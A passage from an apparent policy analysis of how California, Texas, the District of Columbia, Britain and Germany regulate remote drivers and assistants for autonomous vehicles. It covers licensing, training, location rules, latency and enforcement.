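The regulations require a "valid" licence but do not specify which countries' licences count. The DMV has told a committee of the state legislature that foreign licences count, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on June 8. The paper concludes that remote operations can take place outside the United States. Waymo can therefore keep using assistants with Philippine licences.

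Employing a remote driver abroad would be harder. Companies must enrol remote drivers in California's Employer Pull Notice Program, through which the DMV alerts employers to changes in a driver's driving record. It is unclear how the DMV could do this for someone whose record is in the Philippines.

The licence requirement has no exception for disability, so Motional's few unlicensed assistants could not assist its vehicles on California's roads, even if they did well in training.

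Training must cover the driving system, the tools, and when to pass a problem to someone else. The regulations set no minimum hours or pass mark, and the company designs the tests. They also do not specifically require training on California's traffic laws, so an assistant with a foreign licence could apparently meet all the listed requirements without being tested on those laws.

Remote drivers of heavy-duty vehicles may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period. The California State Assembly paper notes that other remote drivers have no such limit, although the state's taxi and ride-hailing drivers must take a six-hour break after driving 12 hours in a day. Remote assistants have no limit either, so Aurora's 12-hour shifts for assistants would be allowed. The rules also don't require drug and alcohol tests for assistants, a gap that Senator Markey had complained about.

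### What changed, and when

California's previous rules for driverless vehicles took effect in April 2018. They required a communication link between the vehicle and a remote operator, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). They also set standards for test drivers inside the car, including three years' driving experience, no more than one violation point and no drink-driving conviction in ten years. The 2026 regulations apply nearly the same standards to remote drivers. According to the California State Assembly, the requirements for assistants are new.

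The sections on remote staff apparently applied from April 28, because they set no later start date and no transition period for people already doing the job. The California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that it would phase in some other provisions.

Since July 1, companies running lighter driverless vehicles have had to provide an emergency telephone line, and staff who have "situational awareness" of the vehicle must answer within 30 seconds. Before this rule, Waymo left city dispatchers on hold for much longer during the San Francisco power cut. The regulations set no minimum number of assistants, and companies only have to describe how they decide how many to have available.

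Companies must also report vehicles that get stuck in a traffic lane. For driverless testing, this requirement began 120 days after the regulations took effect, or in late August if they took effect on the day they were adopted. Commercial services report quarterly, and their first reports cover July to September. The reports must describe any attempt by a remote assistant to move the vehicle, so the DMV will get some of the information that companies withheld from Markey.

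But a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it away. Nearly all of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut ended with the car driving on by itself, so the company would apparently have had to report at most 64 of them, and the figures would have left out most of the long waits for assistants.

### What companies and unions wanted

The California DMV published a first draft of the rules in August 2024, formally proposed them in April 2025 and revised them twice after receiving comments. Carmakers, technology companies, privacy and consumer advocates and local transport agencies attended its public hearing in June 2025, according to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*.

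Companies won several changes besides the new definitions. The DMV dropped its requirement to report every time a vehicle leaves autonomous mode (a "disengagement") and now requires reports of a narrower set of system failures. It agreed with companies that the disengagement figures included many routine or precautionary interventions and were not a meaningful measure of safety.

The companies had less success in limiting the safety case they must submit. The DMV rejected some commenters' objection that its definition of a safety case went beyond the industry's usual one, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. For driverless vehicles, the safety case must describe how the company trains remote staff, what they can see, and the average and maximum latency of the connection. The regulations don't restrict where remote staff are based, but the latency requirement could reveal a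 problem with a distant centre.

Companies must describe the evidence for their safety case but need not submit all of it, because the California DMV reasoned that the full evidence could be highly technical and voluminous. An official checking a company's training may therefore read a good description of the programme without seeing anybody's test results.

FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, strongly opposed the decision to allow driverless heavy trucks. The union has promised legal action, and some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the regulations. Better training for remote staff would probably not satisfy the Teamsters, because they object to removing the driver from the truck.

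Safety campaigners also want stronger government standards. The California State Assembly paper cites a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety in which 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars and 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. These results show general support for regulation, but are little help in choosing between specific rules, such as a licence requirement and a limit on working hours.

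### Sanctions on the company

California enforces these rules through the permits that companies need to test or run autonomous vehicles. The permit holder is the "manufacturer", which includes a company that installs its driving system in another firm's cars. If a vendor uses an untrained assistant, the DMV can act against the manufacturer, but the regulations set no penalty for the vendor or the assistant.

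Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. These sanctions were so severe that it seldom used them. In August 2023, after cars from the robotaxi company Cruise blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine, the DMV instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet.

Two months later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before the dragging began. The DMV had sanctioned only one other company, Pony.ai. It did so once after a crash and again over test drivers with safety violations, according to the California State Assembly. The second Pony.ai sanction is a useful precedent because it held a company responsible for the qualifications of its staff.

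The DMV can now also reduce a company's fleet, area or operating hours, or require a person on board. These options make it more plausible that the DMV will enforce the staff rules. It would probably not shut down a service that makes more than a million trips a month because one assistant's certificate had expired, but it might reduce the fleet until the company fixed its records.

The DMV must normally give 15 days' notice before suspending or revoking a testing permit, and 30 days' notice for a commercial service permit. It can act immediately if there is an imminent hazard. A company can request a hearing, but an immediate suspension stays in force in the meantime.

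### Checking a training record from Manila

Suppose an assistant in Manila, employed by a vendor, wrongly tells a car in Los Angeles that a school bus's signals are off. A DMV inspector in Sacramento wants to know whether the assistant had passed the company's test for that question.

The inspector can send the company a formal request for information, and the company risks its permit if it does not respond. A routine check would be harder, because these requests concern incidents and suspected violations, and the regulations do not specifically open assistants' training records to inspection. For staff in the remote centre who are the equivalent of truck drivers, a company must keep records of working hours and drug tests available for inspection at its terminal.

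The company then sends a list of its assistants and the requests each one can answer. The regulations require the list to include each assistant's "true first name", probably a mistake for the "true full name" they require elsewhere. They set no method for establishing an assistant's identity, so the list could contain a stolen name.

The inspector would need help from the Philippine authorities to verify the licence, and the regulations do not provide for that. The inspector could check the training by requesting the dated test results and login records and looking for contradictions. A vendor could easily forge a certificate, but forging several consistent sets of records would be harder, especially if the operating company's own servers had stored some of them.

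An inspector who visited the centre could get better evidence by asking the assistant to repeat the test. But the regulations give the DMV no specific power to inspect remote operations centres, and a Californian official has no authority to enter premises in the Philippines without permission. The company could arrange a visit or hire an independent auditor, though a vendor that knew the date could prepare.

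The inspector therefore depends heavily on the company to check its vendor. The company has a strong reason to do so, because the California DMV can suspend or revoke its commercial permit if a contractor submits misleading information. The person who completes a plan or report for a commercial permit application must also sign it under penalty of perjury. But these penalties deter much less if the company expects nobody to discover a false record, and they don't help if the vendor has deceived the company too.

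The DMV could reduce this dependence by writing its own exam on California's road rules and having an independent test centre administer it wherever assistants work. The centre could check each candidate's identity and send the result directly to the DMV. This would give the DMV one piece of evidence that did not come from the company or its vendor, though it would not show whether an assistant could use that company's tools.

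### Texas and the District of Columbia

Texas also enforces its rules through the company. A law that took effect in late May 2026 requires companies to obtain authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict, suspend or revoke it. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes requirements for the company and the vehicle, such as an on-board camera, but none for the qualifications of remote staff.

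A draft bill in the District of Columbia, dated November 9, 2026, would let the Department of For-Hire Vehicles limit remote operators' hours, require them to hold a driving licence, and set a ratio of remote operators to vehicles (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). California does not limit assistants' hours or set a staffing ratio. The District's regulator could adjust its standards without new legislation, but it might also choose not to set any.

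A ratio would be difficult to define because companies share assistants between cities. The draft caps each company's fleet at 200 vehicles, which would need five assistants on duty at Waymo's worldwide average of about 43 vehicles per assistant, based on its figures in February. If those five worked only with cars in the District, a power cut could quickly overwhelm them. A shared pool of 70 could cope better, unless other cities needed help at the same time. The regulator would have to decide whether assistants in a shared pool counted towards the District's ratio, and how to stop a company from counting the same person in several cities.

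## Should remote operators have to be in the same country?

California has no rule on where remote operators work, but two proposals would restrict their location directly. The BUILD America 250 Act would require the remote staff of driverless trucks and buses to work inside the United States. In Britain, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, recommended in 2023 making it a crime to drive a vehicle on British roads from abroad. Neither proposal was in force by late 2026.

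### The American bill

The bill would require remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers to be in the United States or an American territory, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs On A U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). A centre in the American territory of Guam, a Pacific island nearly 10,000 km from Los Angeles, would comply, while one in Tijuana, Mexico, about 200 km from Los Angeles, would not. The rule therefore makes more sense as a way to keep staff within reach of American law than as a way to reduce signal delay.

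Driverless-truck companies may find the bill's licensing rule harder to meet than its location rule. Remote assistants would need a licence for commercial vehicles, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. Aurora already keeps all its assistants in Texas and Pennsylvania but requires only a basic driving licence. Some have commercial licences from earlier jobs in its trucks, and the others would have to get them. Bot Auto, another truck company, has also chosen domestic staff. The location rule would mainly prevent these companies from moving the work abroad later.

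According to CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*, the bill would require a person on board any automated commercial vehicle that carries children or placarded hazardous materials. A remote operator would not be enough for these vehicles, even one in the same country.

The industry's trade association, AVIA, supports the bill's provisions on autonomous trucks. The provisions would override state laws that require a human driver in highly automated commercial vehicles, according to *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*, by Rep. Fong's office. That change is probably worth more to the companies than the freedom to hire assistants abroad.

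The 62 to 2 vote on May 22 was a committee vote (FastDemocracy, *BUILD America 250 Act*, 2026), though some headlines, including the one on Peters and colleagues' summary, described it as passage by the House. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thought at the time that the full House might vote in June or July. By November 6 the House had neither debated nor voted on the bill, according to Davis's *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (2026), an article for a campaign group that opposes the bill.

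Fewer than 20 working days then remained before the end of the Congress, when unfinished bills lapse. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee from January, wants to start negotiations in 2027 from this text, so the location rule could return. However, Davis expects as many as a third of the committee's seats to change hands first. If Congress passed the bill, the Transportation Department would have two years to write the federal standards, according to Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking*.

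The bill would not cover ordinary robotaxis. Federal law generally treats a vehicle as commercial if it weighs more than 10,000 pounds, carries more than eight people for payment, or carries hazardous materials that require warning placards. A five-seat robotaxi meets none of these conditions. Waymo, the only one of Markey's seven companies with assistants abroad, could therefore keep them even if the bill became law.

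Separate committees in the House and Senate handle broader rules for autonomous vehicles, and in June Holland & Knight could not predict whether either would act before the end of the term. Markey has promised a bill that would set standards for where remote assistants are located. It could cover robotaxis, depending on how he drafts it.

### Britain's advice and the problem of jurisdiction

British law does not expressly require a driver to be inside the vehicle. The government therefore asked the Law Commission how it should regulate people who drive from elsewhere. The Commission heard suggestions that companies might base their drivers in Estonia or Belarus, where wages are lower.

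The Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023) concludes that English courts could probably try a remote driver who was abroad. Under a 2004 precedent, they can hear a case if a substantial part of the offence took place in England and Wales. Dangerous driving on an English road should meet that test, though no court has applied it to a remote driver.

The practical difficulties are greater. If a remotely driven car swerves across a road in Leeds and police suspect that its driver in Minsk is drunk, they have to identify the driver and then obtain a breath test. Blood alcohol typically falls by about 15 mg per 100 ml each hour, so a driver with 100 mg would drop below the English limit of 80 mg in about 80 minutes. British police are unlikely to secure a test in Belarus that quickly.

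Even if the police found evidence, extradition could be slow or fail. The commission cites the public anger after the United States failed to extradite the driver involved in the death of the motorcyclist Harry Dunn in 2019. Regulators could not inspect the company's centre to check staffing and rest breaks, and might be unable to collect a fine if the company had no assets in Britain.

The commission therefore recommended that the government refuse permission for any trial with a driver abroad. In the longer term, Parliament would create a new offence of driving remotely from outside the territory the law covers. The government could exempt countries whose agreements with Britain made the rules enforceable there. Police could stop and seize a vehicle if they reasonably believed its driver was abroad.

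Seizing the car is a sensible way to enforce the rule because the car is in Britain even when the driver is not. It also puts pressure on the company, which loses the use of the car. But police can't tell by looking at a car whether its driver is abroad. Transport for London, the capital's transport authority, warned that it could be hard to prove that somebody was driving from abroad. Police would probably need a tip-off or the company's own records.

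The Law Commission's *Remote driving* (2023), an analysis of consultation responses, reports that 18 of 29 respondents supported a ban on remote driving from abroad and three, all developers, opposed it. Most of the other eight thought that some prohibition might be necessary at first. Imperium Drive, one of the three opponents, argued that no ban was necessary if the company took full responsibility for its drivers. Wayve, a self-driving company, would have allowed driving from abroad for automated vehicles whose operators could provide evidence of safety and meet the insurance requirements.

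These conditions would meet some of the objections. A company with British assets and a British licence could lose them, and its insurer could compensate victims wherever the driver was. But British police still could not reach a drunk driver in Minsk, even though the company had promised to accept responsibility. This is a good reason for a location rule for remote driving, at least until Britain and the driver's country have an agreement that lets police obtain evidence quickly.

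The case for requiring operators to be in the same country is weaker for remote assistants because they face much less criminal liability than drivers. An assistant who carelessly gave a wrong answer might not have committed a driving offence, so moving the job to Leeds would not necessarily make a prosecution possible. Inspectors would still benefit from being able to visit the centre. StreetDrone, another developer, supported a ban on driving from abroad but thought assistance from abroad might be acceptable after further analysis.

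The distinction between assisting and driving would matter a great deal under a criminal law. The Law Commission says that a person who tells a car to pull over is assisting if the car changes lane and finds a stopping place by itself, but driving if the car only brakes in its lane. California requires remote assistants to be able to stop a vehicle in its current path. An assistant in Manila who used that function on a car in London could therefore commit the proposed offence.

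The commission also recommended a licence for the operating company. Applicants would have to operate within Great Britain, and the government would define what that meant. A strict definition could keep assistants in the country too. Einride, a Swedish truck company, suggested letting foreign companies appoint a British agent instead. An agent could receive legal papers and hold records, but could not give inspectors access to a centre in another country.

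### British licensing since 2024

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensing companies that oversee vehicles with no responsible person on board. Almost all of the Act depends on further regulations, according to SHMA's *UK government’s call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation* (2026). Between December 2025 and March 2026, the government asked for evidence on operator licensing and other subjects in a document with 125 questions. TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched* reported that another consultation would follow in the second half of 2026, once the government had drafted the framework.

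Passenger services are moving faster. The government laid regulations for passenger-service permits before Parliament on April 23, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport and Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles closed consultation*. The Department for Transport's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026) announced that applications for a pilot scheme had opened on May 22 and that passengers might be able to book journeys later that year.

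In September, the government was still consulting on the general safety principles for automated vehicles, which ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) broadly supported. Companies can therefore apply to carry passengers before the government settles the licensing rules for operators. Until then, any restriction on where their remote assistants work would have to come from the conditions of each permit.

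### Delay

Supporters of location rules often argue that distance makes a remote operator slower. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to its Philippine ones. At 30 mph, a car travels 13.4 metres a second, so in those times it covers:

13.4 × 0.15 = 2.0 metres

13.4 × 0.25 = 3.4 metres

A remote driver would see the road as it was 2.0 metres earlier from an American centre, or 3.4 metres earlier from a Philippine one. If the command to brake took equally long to travel back, the car would cover 4.0 or 6.7 metres because of the connection alone. A driver who needed one second to react would add another 13.4 metres, bringing the total before braking began to 17.4 metres with the American centre and 20.1 with the Philippine one. The extra 2.7 metres could determine whether the car stopped before it reached a pedestrian.

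Waymo's American connection might not be good enough for remote driving either. Its round trip would take about 300 milliseconds, the delay that Markey's office said could make remote driving dangerous. The medians also don't show how slow the slowest messages are, and Waymo did not give the worst-case figures that Markey asked for. A remote driver needs a consistent connection as well as a fast one, because it is hard to steer a car whose response time keeps changing.

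Waymo replied that physical distance matters much less than "network distance", which depends on the route a signal takes and the equipment it passes through. It cites as evidence the equal latency of its two American centres. Nuro's assistants for American vehicles are all in the United States, yet it reports a total delay of "just a few hundred milliseconds", so a domestic centre does not guarantee a very fast connection.

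Distance does matter across the Pacific, however. San Francisco is about 11,200 km from Manila, so a signal in optical fibre takes at least 56 milliseconds to get there. Distance probably accounts for roughly half of the extra 100 milliseconds on Waymo's Philippine connections, and better equipment could not remove that part. A limit on latency would still address the problem more directly than a location rule, because it would also exclude a domestic centre with a slow connection.

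Delay matters much less when a stopped car needs advice. If an assistant takes ten seconds to study the scene and answer, a connection to the Philippines adds about 0.2 seconds to the round trip, and the car stays still throughout. A cyclist riding at 15 mph would travel about 67 metres in those ten seconds, and only 1.3 metres more during the extra delay. The car therefore has to check for cyclists just before it moves, wherever the assistant is. Zoox makes the same point about outdated guidance.

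Some cars keep driving while they wait for advice. At 30 mph, a car would cover 134 metres during a ten-second exchange, so it could not rely on an assistant in either country to prevent a crash. Waymo says its requests for advice are not designed to prevent crashes. The argument about delay therefore applies mainly to companies that drive cars remotely. Tesla is the only one of Markey's seven companies that does, and all its remote operators are already in the United States.

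### Knowledge of local roads

A driver from another country may misread a situation that local people understand. MACS, a committee that advises the Scottish government on disabled people's transport, asked whether foreign operators would know how the different types of British pedestrian crossing work. Transport for London worried that people who drive in several countries in quick succession might confuse the rules.

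Training can correct some of this, and developers who supported driving from abroad accepted that it was necessary. Wayve said staff would need to learn British driving habits as well as the Highway Code, the official guide to the rules of the road. It added that they might need to speak to passengers.

Being in the same country only roughly indicates whether an operator has this knowledge. The assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was in Michigan, and an assistant in Arizona may never have driven in Boston. Tesla tries to recruit people who already know local driving laws, preferably from ride-hailing work. This matches the knowledge the job needs more closely than a rule that operators must be in the United States.

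Companies could settle much of this argument by publishing error rates for each centre and each type of request. If Waymo's Philippine assistants made more mistakes about school buses than its American ones, the company could send those questions only to the Americans. The argument about local knowledge would be much weaker if the error rates were no higher in the Philippines. Both groups would have to be tested on the same recorded scenes, because the American event team handles the most complex events.

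### Cyberattacks and foreign governments

Markey warned that hostile actors could take over an overseas centre, but an attacker could also break into a poorly protected centre in Texas over the internet from anywhere. The North Korean workers who used laptops in American homes also showed that someone abroad can control a computer in the right country.

Location matters more when the attacker is a government. A state can order a vendor on its territory to hand over access, pressure employees through their families, or send police into the building. Encryption protects the connection to the car, but it cannot stop an authorised employee from using that connection under orders.

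The size of this risk depends on the country. The Philippines is a treaty ally of the United States, while Belarus is a close partner of Russia. A rule that excluded only hostile governments would address most of the danger. The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, which restricts hardware and software linked to China or Russia, is already a model for this in American law. Waymo told Markey that it strongly supports that rule.

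Waymo also argued that centres in several places make its service harder to attack, because another centre can take over if one fails. This is true of an attack that shuts a centre down. It does not help against an intruder who wants to send false answers, since each additional centre is another place to break in. If each of four centres had an independent 1% chance of a serious intrusion in a year, the chance of at least one intrusion would be:

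1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%

The calculation is the same whether the centres are in one country or four. A company can reduce the risk by limiting what each centre can do, as Waymo does by reserving its most complex events for its American team.

### Jobs, night shifts and backup sites

Requiring remote operators to be in the same country would create some jobs there, but not many. If Waymo had roughly 300 assistants in February, about half of them in the Philippines, such a rule for robotaxis would have moved around 150 jobs. The number has probably grown with the service. Waymo says its assistants are a small part of its workforce compared with the mechanics, electricians and depot staff it needs in the cities it serves.

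In trucking, a location rule would protect the remote assistant's job but not the driver's. The BUILD America 250 Act addresses the change in work separately, with grants to train licensed drivers and technicians on automated systems. The grants would start at $27.5 million in the 2027 budget year, according to Hoodline.

Higher wages could also affect safety. If an American assistant cost twice as much as a Philippine one, the same budget would hire half as many, and cars would wait longer for help during a power cut. A government that wanted both domestic staff and quick responses would also need to set a staffing or response-time standard.

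Waymo defends its overseas centres partly by saying that they help it provide cover around the clock. Manila is 15 hours ahead of San Francisco in summer, so a shift from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. in Manila covers 5 p.m. to 2 a.m. in San Francisco. People working during the day are likely to be more alert than people on a night shift. However, Waymo does not say that it schedules its Philippine staff this way, and one of the shifts it describes runs from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m.

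An American company could get much the same benefit by employing operators in Guam, a US territory. Guam is 17 hours ahead of San Francisco in summer, so a day shift there from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. covers 3 p.m. to midnight in San Francisco. Labour costs would probably be higher than in Manila, and Guam's small population would limit recruitment.

Domestic centres can also back each other up if they are far enough apart that one storm or power cut would not close both, as Waymo's centres in Arizona and Michigan are. Tesla uses its staff in Palo Alto as a reserve for Austin. An overseas centre gives extra protection against a disaster that affects the whole country, such as a national telecommunications failure, but such a failure might also disconnect the cars.

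### Making a location rule work

A location rule needs to define clearly who it covers. The American bill names three jobs, so a company might try to avoid the rule by giving the work a different title. Suppose a worker in Manila looks at a video and labels an object as an empty bag, and an assistant in Texas then clicks "approve" without looking. The worker in Manila would have made the decision, even though the assistant in Texas was officially responsible for it. A better rule would cover anyone whose live input could change what the vehicle does, regardless of job title.

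That definition would still leave some hard cases. A worker who checks whether a car is clean could affect its next trip without influencing how it drives. Legislators could exempt such workers, as long as the software prevented them from answering questions about the road.

Staff could also break a location rule by travelling. The American bill's wording concerns where people are, not their nationality or where they usually live, so an American who logged in during a holiday in Toronto would not comply. The simplest protection is to allow the work only from fixed desks in a supervised centre, since a network address alone is poor evidence of where someone is. Travel within the UK would also be a problem. The Law Commission's advice covers England and Wales and might extend to Scotland, so a driver in Belfast would need an exemption.

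Subcontracting creates another gap. An operating company may hire an American vendor that passes its overnight work to a firm in another country. If the law punishes only the direct employer, the operating company can say it did not know. The British proposal against unlicensed remote driving would also apply to anyone who causes or permits it. A location rule could use the same wording and require the operating company to keep a list of every site and employer involved. The commission wanted licensed companies to keep staff records in Britain, which would let inspectors compare shifts with logins without first asking a foreign vendor.

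A strict same-country rule can be hard to uphold in an emergency. If a fire closed the only domestic centre, a regulator might prefer trained staff in Manila to hundreds of unattended cars. But those staff could help at short notice only if the company kept their training and equipment ready all year, and an intruder could exploit their connection to the cars even when there was no emergency. A regulator could allow an overseas reserve on the condition that the staff's accounts stayed locked until an official approved their use. Alternatively, it could require the company to have a second domestic centre, which would be more expensive but simpler to police.

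Trade agreements may limit a government's power to require remote operators to be in the same country. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada generally forbids each country from requiring a foreign company to have a local office or be resident there in order to sell services across the border. Britain has made similar promises to the European Union, which includes Estonia. These agreements have exceptions and reservations, and the outcome of a dispute could depend on whether remote assistance counts as transport, computing or business support.

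A government would probably defend a location rule as a safety or national security measure. That defence would be more convincing if the rule applied to work that could affect a vehicle's movement, and exempted countries that let foreign inspectors in and shared evidence. It would weaken the defence if ministers had promoted the rule as a way to protect jobs.

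## Germany, Japan and China: legal duties for the remote supervisor

A German ordinance in force since December 2025 allows people to drive cars, buses or lorries remotely on public roads only if they are in Germany. Britain and the United States were still considering this kind of location rule in late 2026. People who only advise a driverless vehicle come under separate German rules, and the requirements for that job do not specify a country.

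### Germany's technical supervisors

Germany's rules for driverless vehicles are in the much-amended Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Gesetze im Internet, 1909), and in an ordinance that adds the details, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Gesetze im Internet, 2022). Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), whom the Act defines as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve its manoeuvres. This makes the supervisor a remote assistant in SAE's terms.

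Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane, and a car can pass only by crossing a solid line. Because driving on would break traffic law, the car must first put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a way round and sends the supervisor data about the scene. The supervisor must assess the proposal, and must approve it if the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic and the data are good enough to judge the situation. In some other situations, the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre for the car to carry out.

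The supervisor must deactivate the driving system when the car signals that this is necessary, and must respond to warnings about the car's condition, but does not have to watch the car constantly. If the car enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately.

The condition about the data is a useful safeguard because a German supervisor with a poor view has no duty to approve anything, and the car stays where it is. The remote assistant who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin may have had a poor view of the bus's signals.

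American companies say their cars would refuse dangerous advice. Germany's Road Traffic Act makes this a condition of operating. The car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and stop safely instead if the manoeuvre would endanger people. It must also stop if the radio link fails or an intruder gains access to the link. But the car can reject a manoeuvre only if it detects the danger, so this requirement might not have prevented the mistake in Austin.

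Germany's 2022 ordinance requires a supervisor to have a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, vehicle, electrical or aerospace engineering. That training should help a supervisor diagnose faults, but it is little evidence that they can interpret a confusing junction on a screen. The supervisor can delegate work to people without an engineering qualification if they have three years' professional experience with transport or vehicles. The manufacturer must retrain these deputies at least once a year and give them a practical exam that includes simulated malfunctions. This exam is probably better evidence of competence than the supervisor's degree.

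The rules do not require supervisors to be in a particular place, but a supervisor in another country would need a deputy near the car. If a defect has caused the car to stop, somebody must drive it manually until the fault is repaired, either from inside the car or, at walking pace, from no more than six metres away with a controller.

### Germany's remote drivers

Germany's ordinance on remote driving, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), is experimental and expires at the end of November 2030. The remote driver is legally the vehicle's driver while steering it. According to *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, the driver is personally responsible for obeying traffic law, while the operating company is liable for crashes even if it was not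 at fault.

| | Technical supervisor | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | Not specified | 21 |
| Driving licence | Valid for the type of vehicle | EU, EEA or Swiss licence for the type of vehicle, held for three years without a break |
| Professional qualification | Engineering degree or technician's certificate | None |
| Reliability | Criminal-record certificate and extracts from driver registers; at most three penalty points | At most three penalty points; serious or repeated offences can also disqualify |
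| Health | Not specified | Standard for drivers who carry passengers, plus hearing and screen-vision requirements |
| Training | By the vehicle's manufacturer | By the operating company, in 11 subjects |
| Employer | Not specified | The operating company |
| Control station | Suitable premises and computer systems | Fixed during driving; personal login key; breath test; attention monitoring |
| Connection | Secure and stable; vehicle stops if it fails | The same, plus a limit on latency |
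| Location | Not specified | Germany |

A German operating company can appoint an outsider to supervise its driverless cars, but the employment rule bars it from using a vendor's staff to drive them. This prevents a subcontractor from quietly passing the work to another firm, but makes it harder to bring in extra drivers at short notice.

The authorities check supervisors' records more directly than remote drivers'. For a supervisor, the operating company must submit the criminal-record certificate and register extracts with its application. For a remote driver, the company submits proof of employment and training, but only confirms that the person meets the other requirements. The authority can ask for evidence of these, but it does not automatically see the driving licence. This seems backwards, since a remote driver controls the vehicle more directly.

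### The control station and the connection

Remote drivers have to take a breath test before work, which is better evidence of sobriety than May Mobility's questionnaire. The driver then logs in with a personal key. During the journey, the station continuously checks that someone is in the driving position and paying attention. If it detects nobody, the vehicle must stop safely. If the driver is present but inattentive, the station gives a warning first.

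These checks may not detect an impostor. The remote driving ordinance requires authentication at the start, but the later checks cover only presence and attention. A driver could log in, pass the breath test and give the seat to someone else. A supervisor in the room could catch this, as could software that kept comparing the driver's face with a stored photograph, but the ordinance does not specifically require either.

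For cars and vans, the screens must show at least 210 degrees horizontally and 40 degrees vertically. The station must also play sounds from around the vehicle, and the driver cannot switch them off. The vehicle and the station authenticate each other with electronic certificates. Tesla's low-speed crashes suggest that requiring a minimum field of view is sensible.

The ordinance also sets a numerical limit on delay. The time for an image to travel from the vehicle's camera to the driver's screen, plus the time for a command to travel back to the vehicle's controls, should not exceed 0.2 seconds. If it does, the station must display a lower maximum speed. At that speed, the vehicle covers the same distance during the longer delay as it would have covered in 0.2 seconds at its original speed. For a car travelling at 50 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds, the new limit is:

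50 × (0.2 ÷ 0.25) = 40 km/h

If the delay continues, the station repeats the calculation from the new speed, which gives 32 km/h and then about 26. If the connection stayed too slow, the car would eventually slow almost to a stop. With the round-trip delay of about 300 milliseconds estimated for Waymo's American centres, a car at 50 km/h would have to slow to 33 km/h, then 22, and so on.

The latency limit would therefore make it hard to drive a car in Germany from another continent, even without a location rule. A station just across the border in France might easily meet the latency limit, but the location rule excludes it. In practice, the location rule mainly keeps the driver within reach of German police and inspectors.

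Remote drivers may drive at up to 80 km/h when the connection is good, about five times Tesla's limit of 10 mph (16 km/h). At that speed, a vehicle covers 4.4 metres during a 0.2-second delay, and more while the driver reacts. The vehicle must also have automatic emergency braking, which does not depend on the connection.

### Who approves and who inspects

Under both regimes, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves the vehicle, then an authority in the relevant state approves its operating area and checks the staffing. For driverless vehicles on federal motorways, a company that manages the motorways for the government approves the area instead.

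The state authority must revoke its approval if it learns that a supervisor no longer qualifies, or that the company has used an unqualified remote driver. Authorities might be as reluctant to use this severe sanction as California's DMV was under its old rules. The 2022 ordinance lists offences that can lead to a fine, but using an unqualified supervisor is not one of them.

German regulators can demand much of the information that the seven American companies withheld from Senator Markey. Under the Road Traffic Act, the operating company must record when and how often supervisors approve alternative manoeuvres, as well as the latency of the connection. The KBA can request these records, along with the supervisor's name and proof of qualifications, if it needs them to monitor safety. Crash victims can also request data they need for a legal claim.

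For remote driving, the company must send the KBA data on every crash, near miss and serious connection failure without waiting for a request. The data cover ten seconds before and after the event and include the driver's certificate, the commands sent and the delay. Records like these would show the quality of the connection during Tesla's Austin crashes, which Tesla's reports left unclear. They would be less useful for establishing what the driver saw, because the required data do not include the video.

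### What approval takes in practice

Approval could take a long time under the old system, which relied on individual exemptions. Vay, a Berlin company, uses remote drivers to deliver hire cars to customers. Hamburg's transport authority required a positive assessment from the testing company TÜV SÜD before Vay could drive without a safety driver in the car. According to Vay, the assessment took more than a year, during which TÜV SÜD reviewed risk analyses and extensive documentation and then tested the driving functions.

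Vay received the exemption in December 2022. In Future Transport-News' *Vay deploys first vehicle without an in-vehicle driver on European public roads*, the company's chief executive says that Vay had been driving cars remotely on public roads in Berlin and Hamburg for more than three years before its first drive in Hamburg without a driver in the car. The exemption covered only a test, and Vay opened its first commercial service in Las Vegas. e-medienportal's *Las Vegas statt Hamburg-Bergedorf* reports that the authorities there gave permission after a trial of a few weeks, while Vay was still waiting for approval in Germany.

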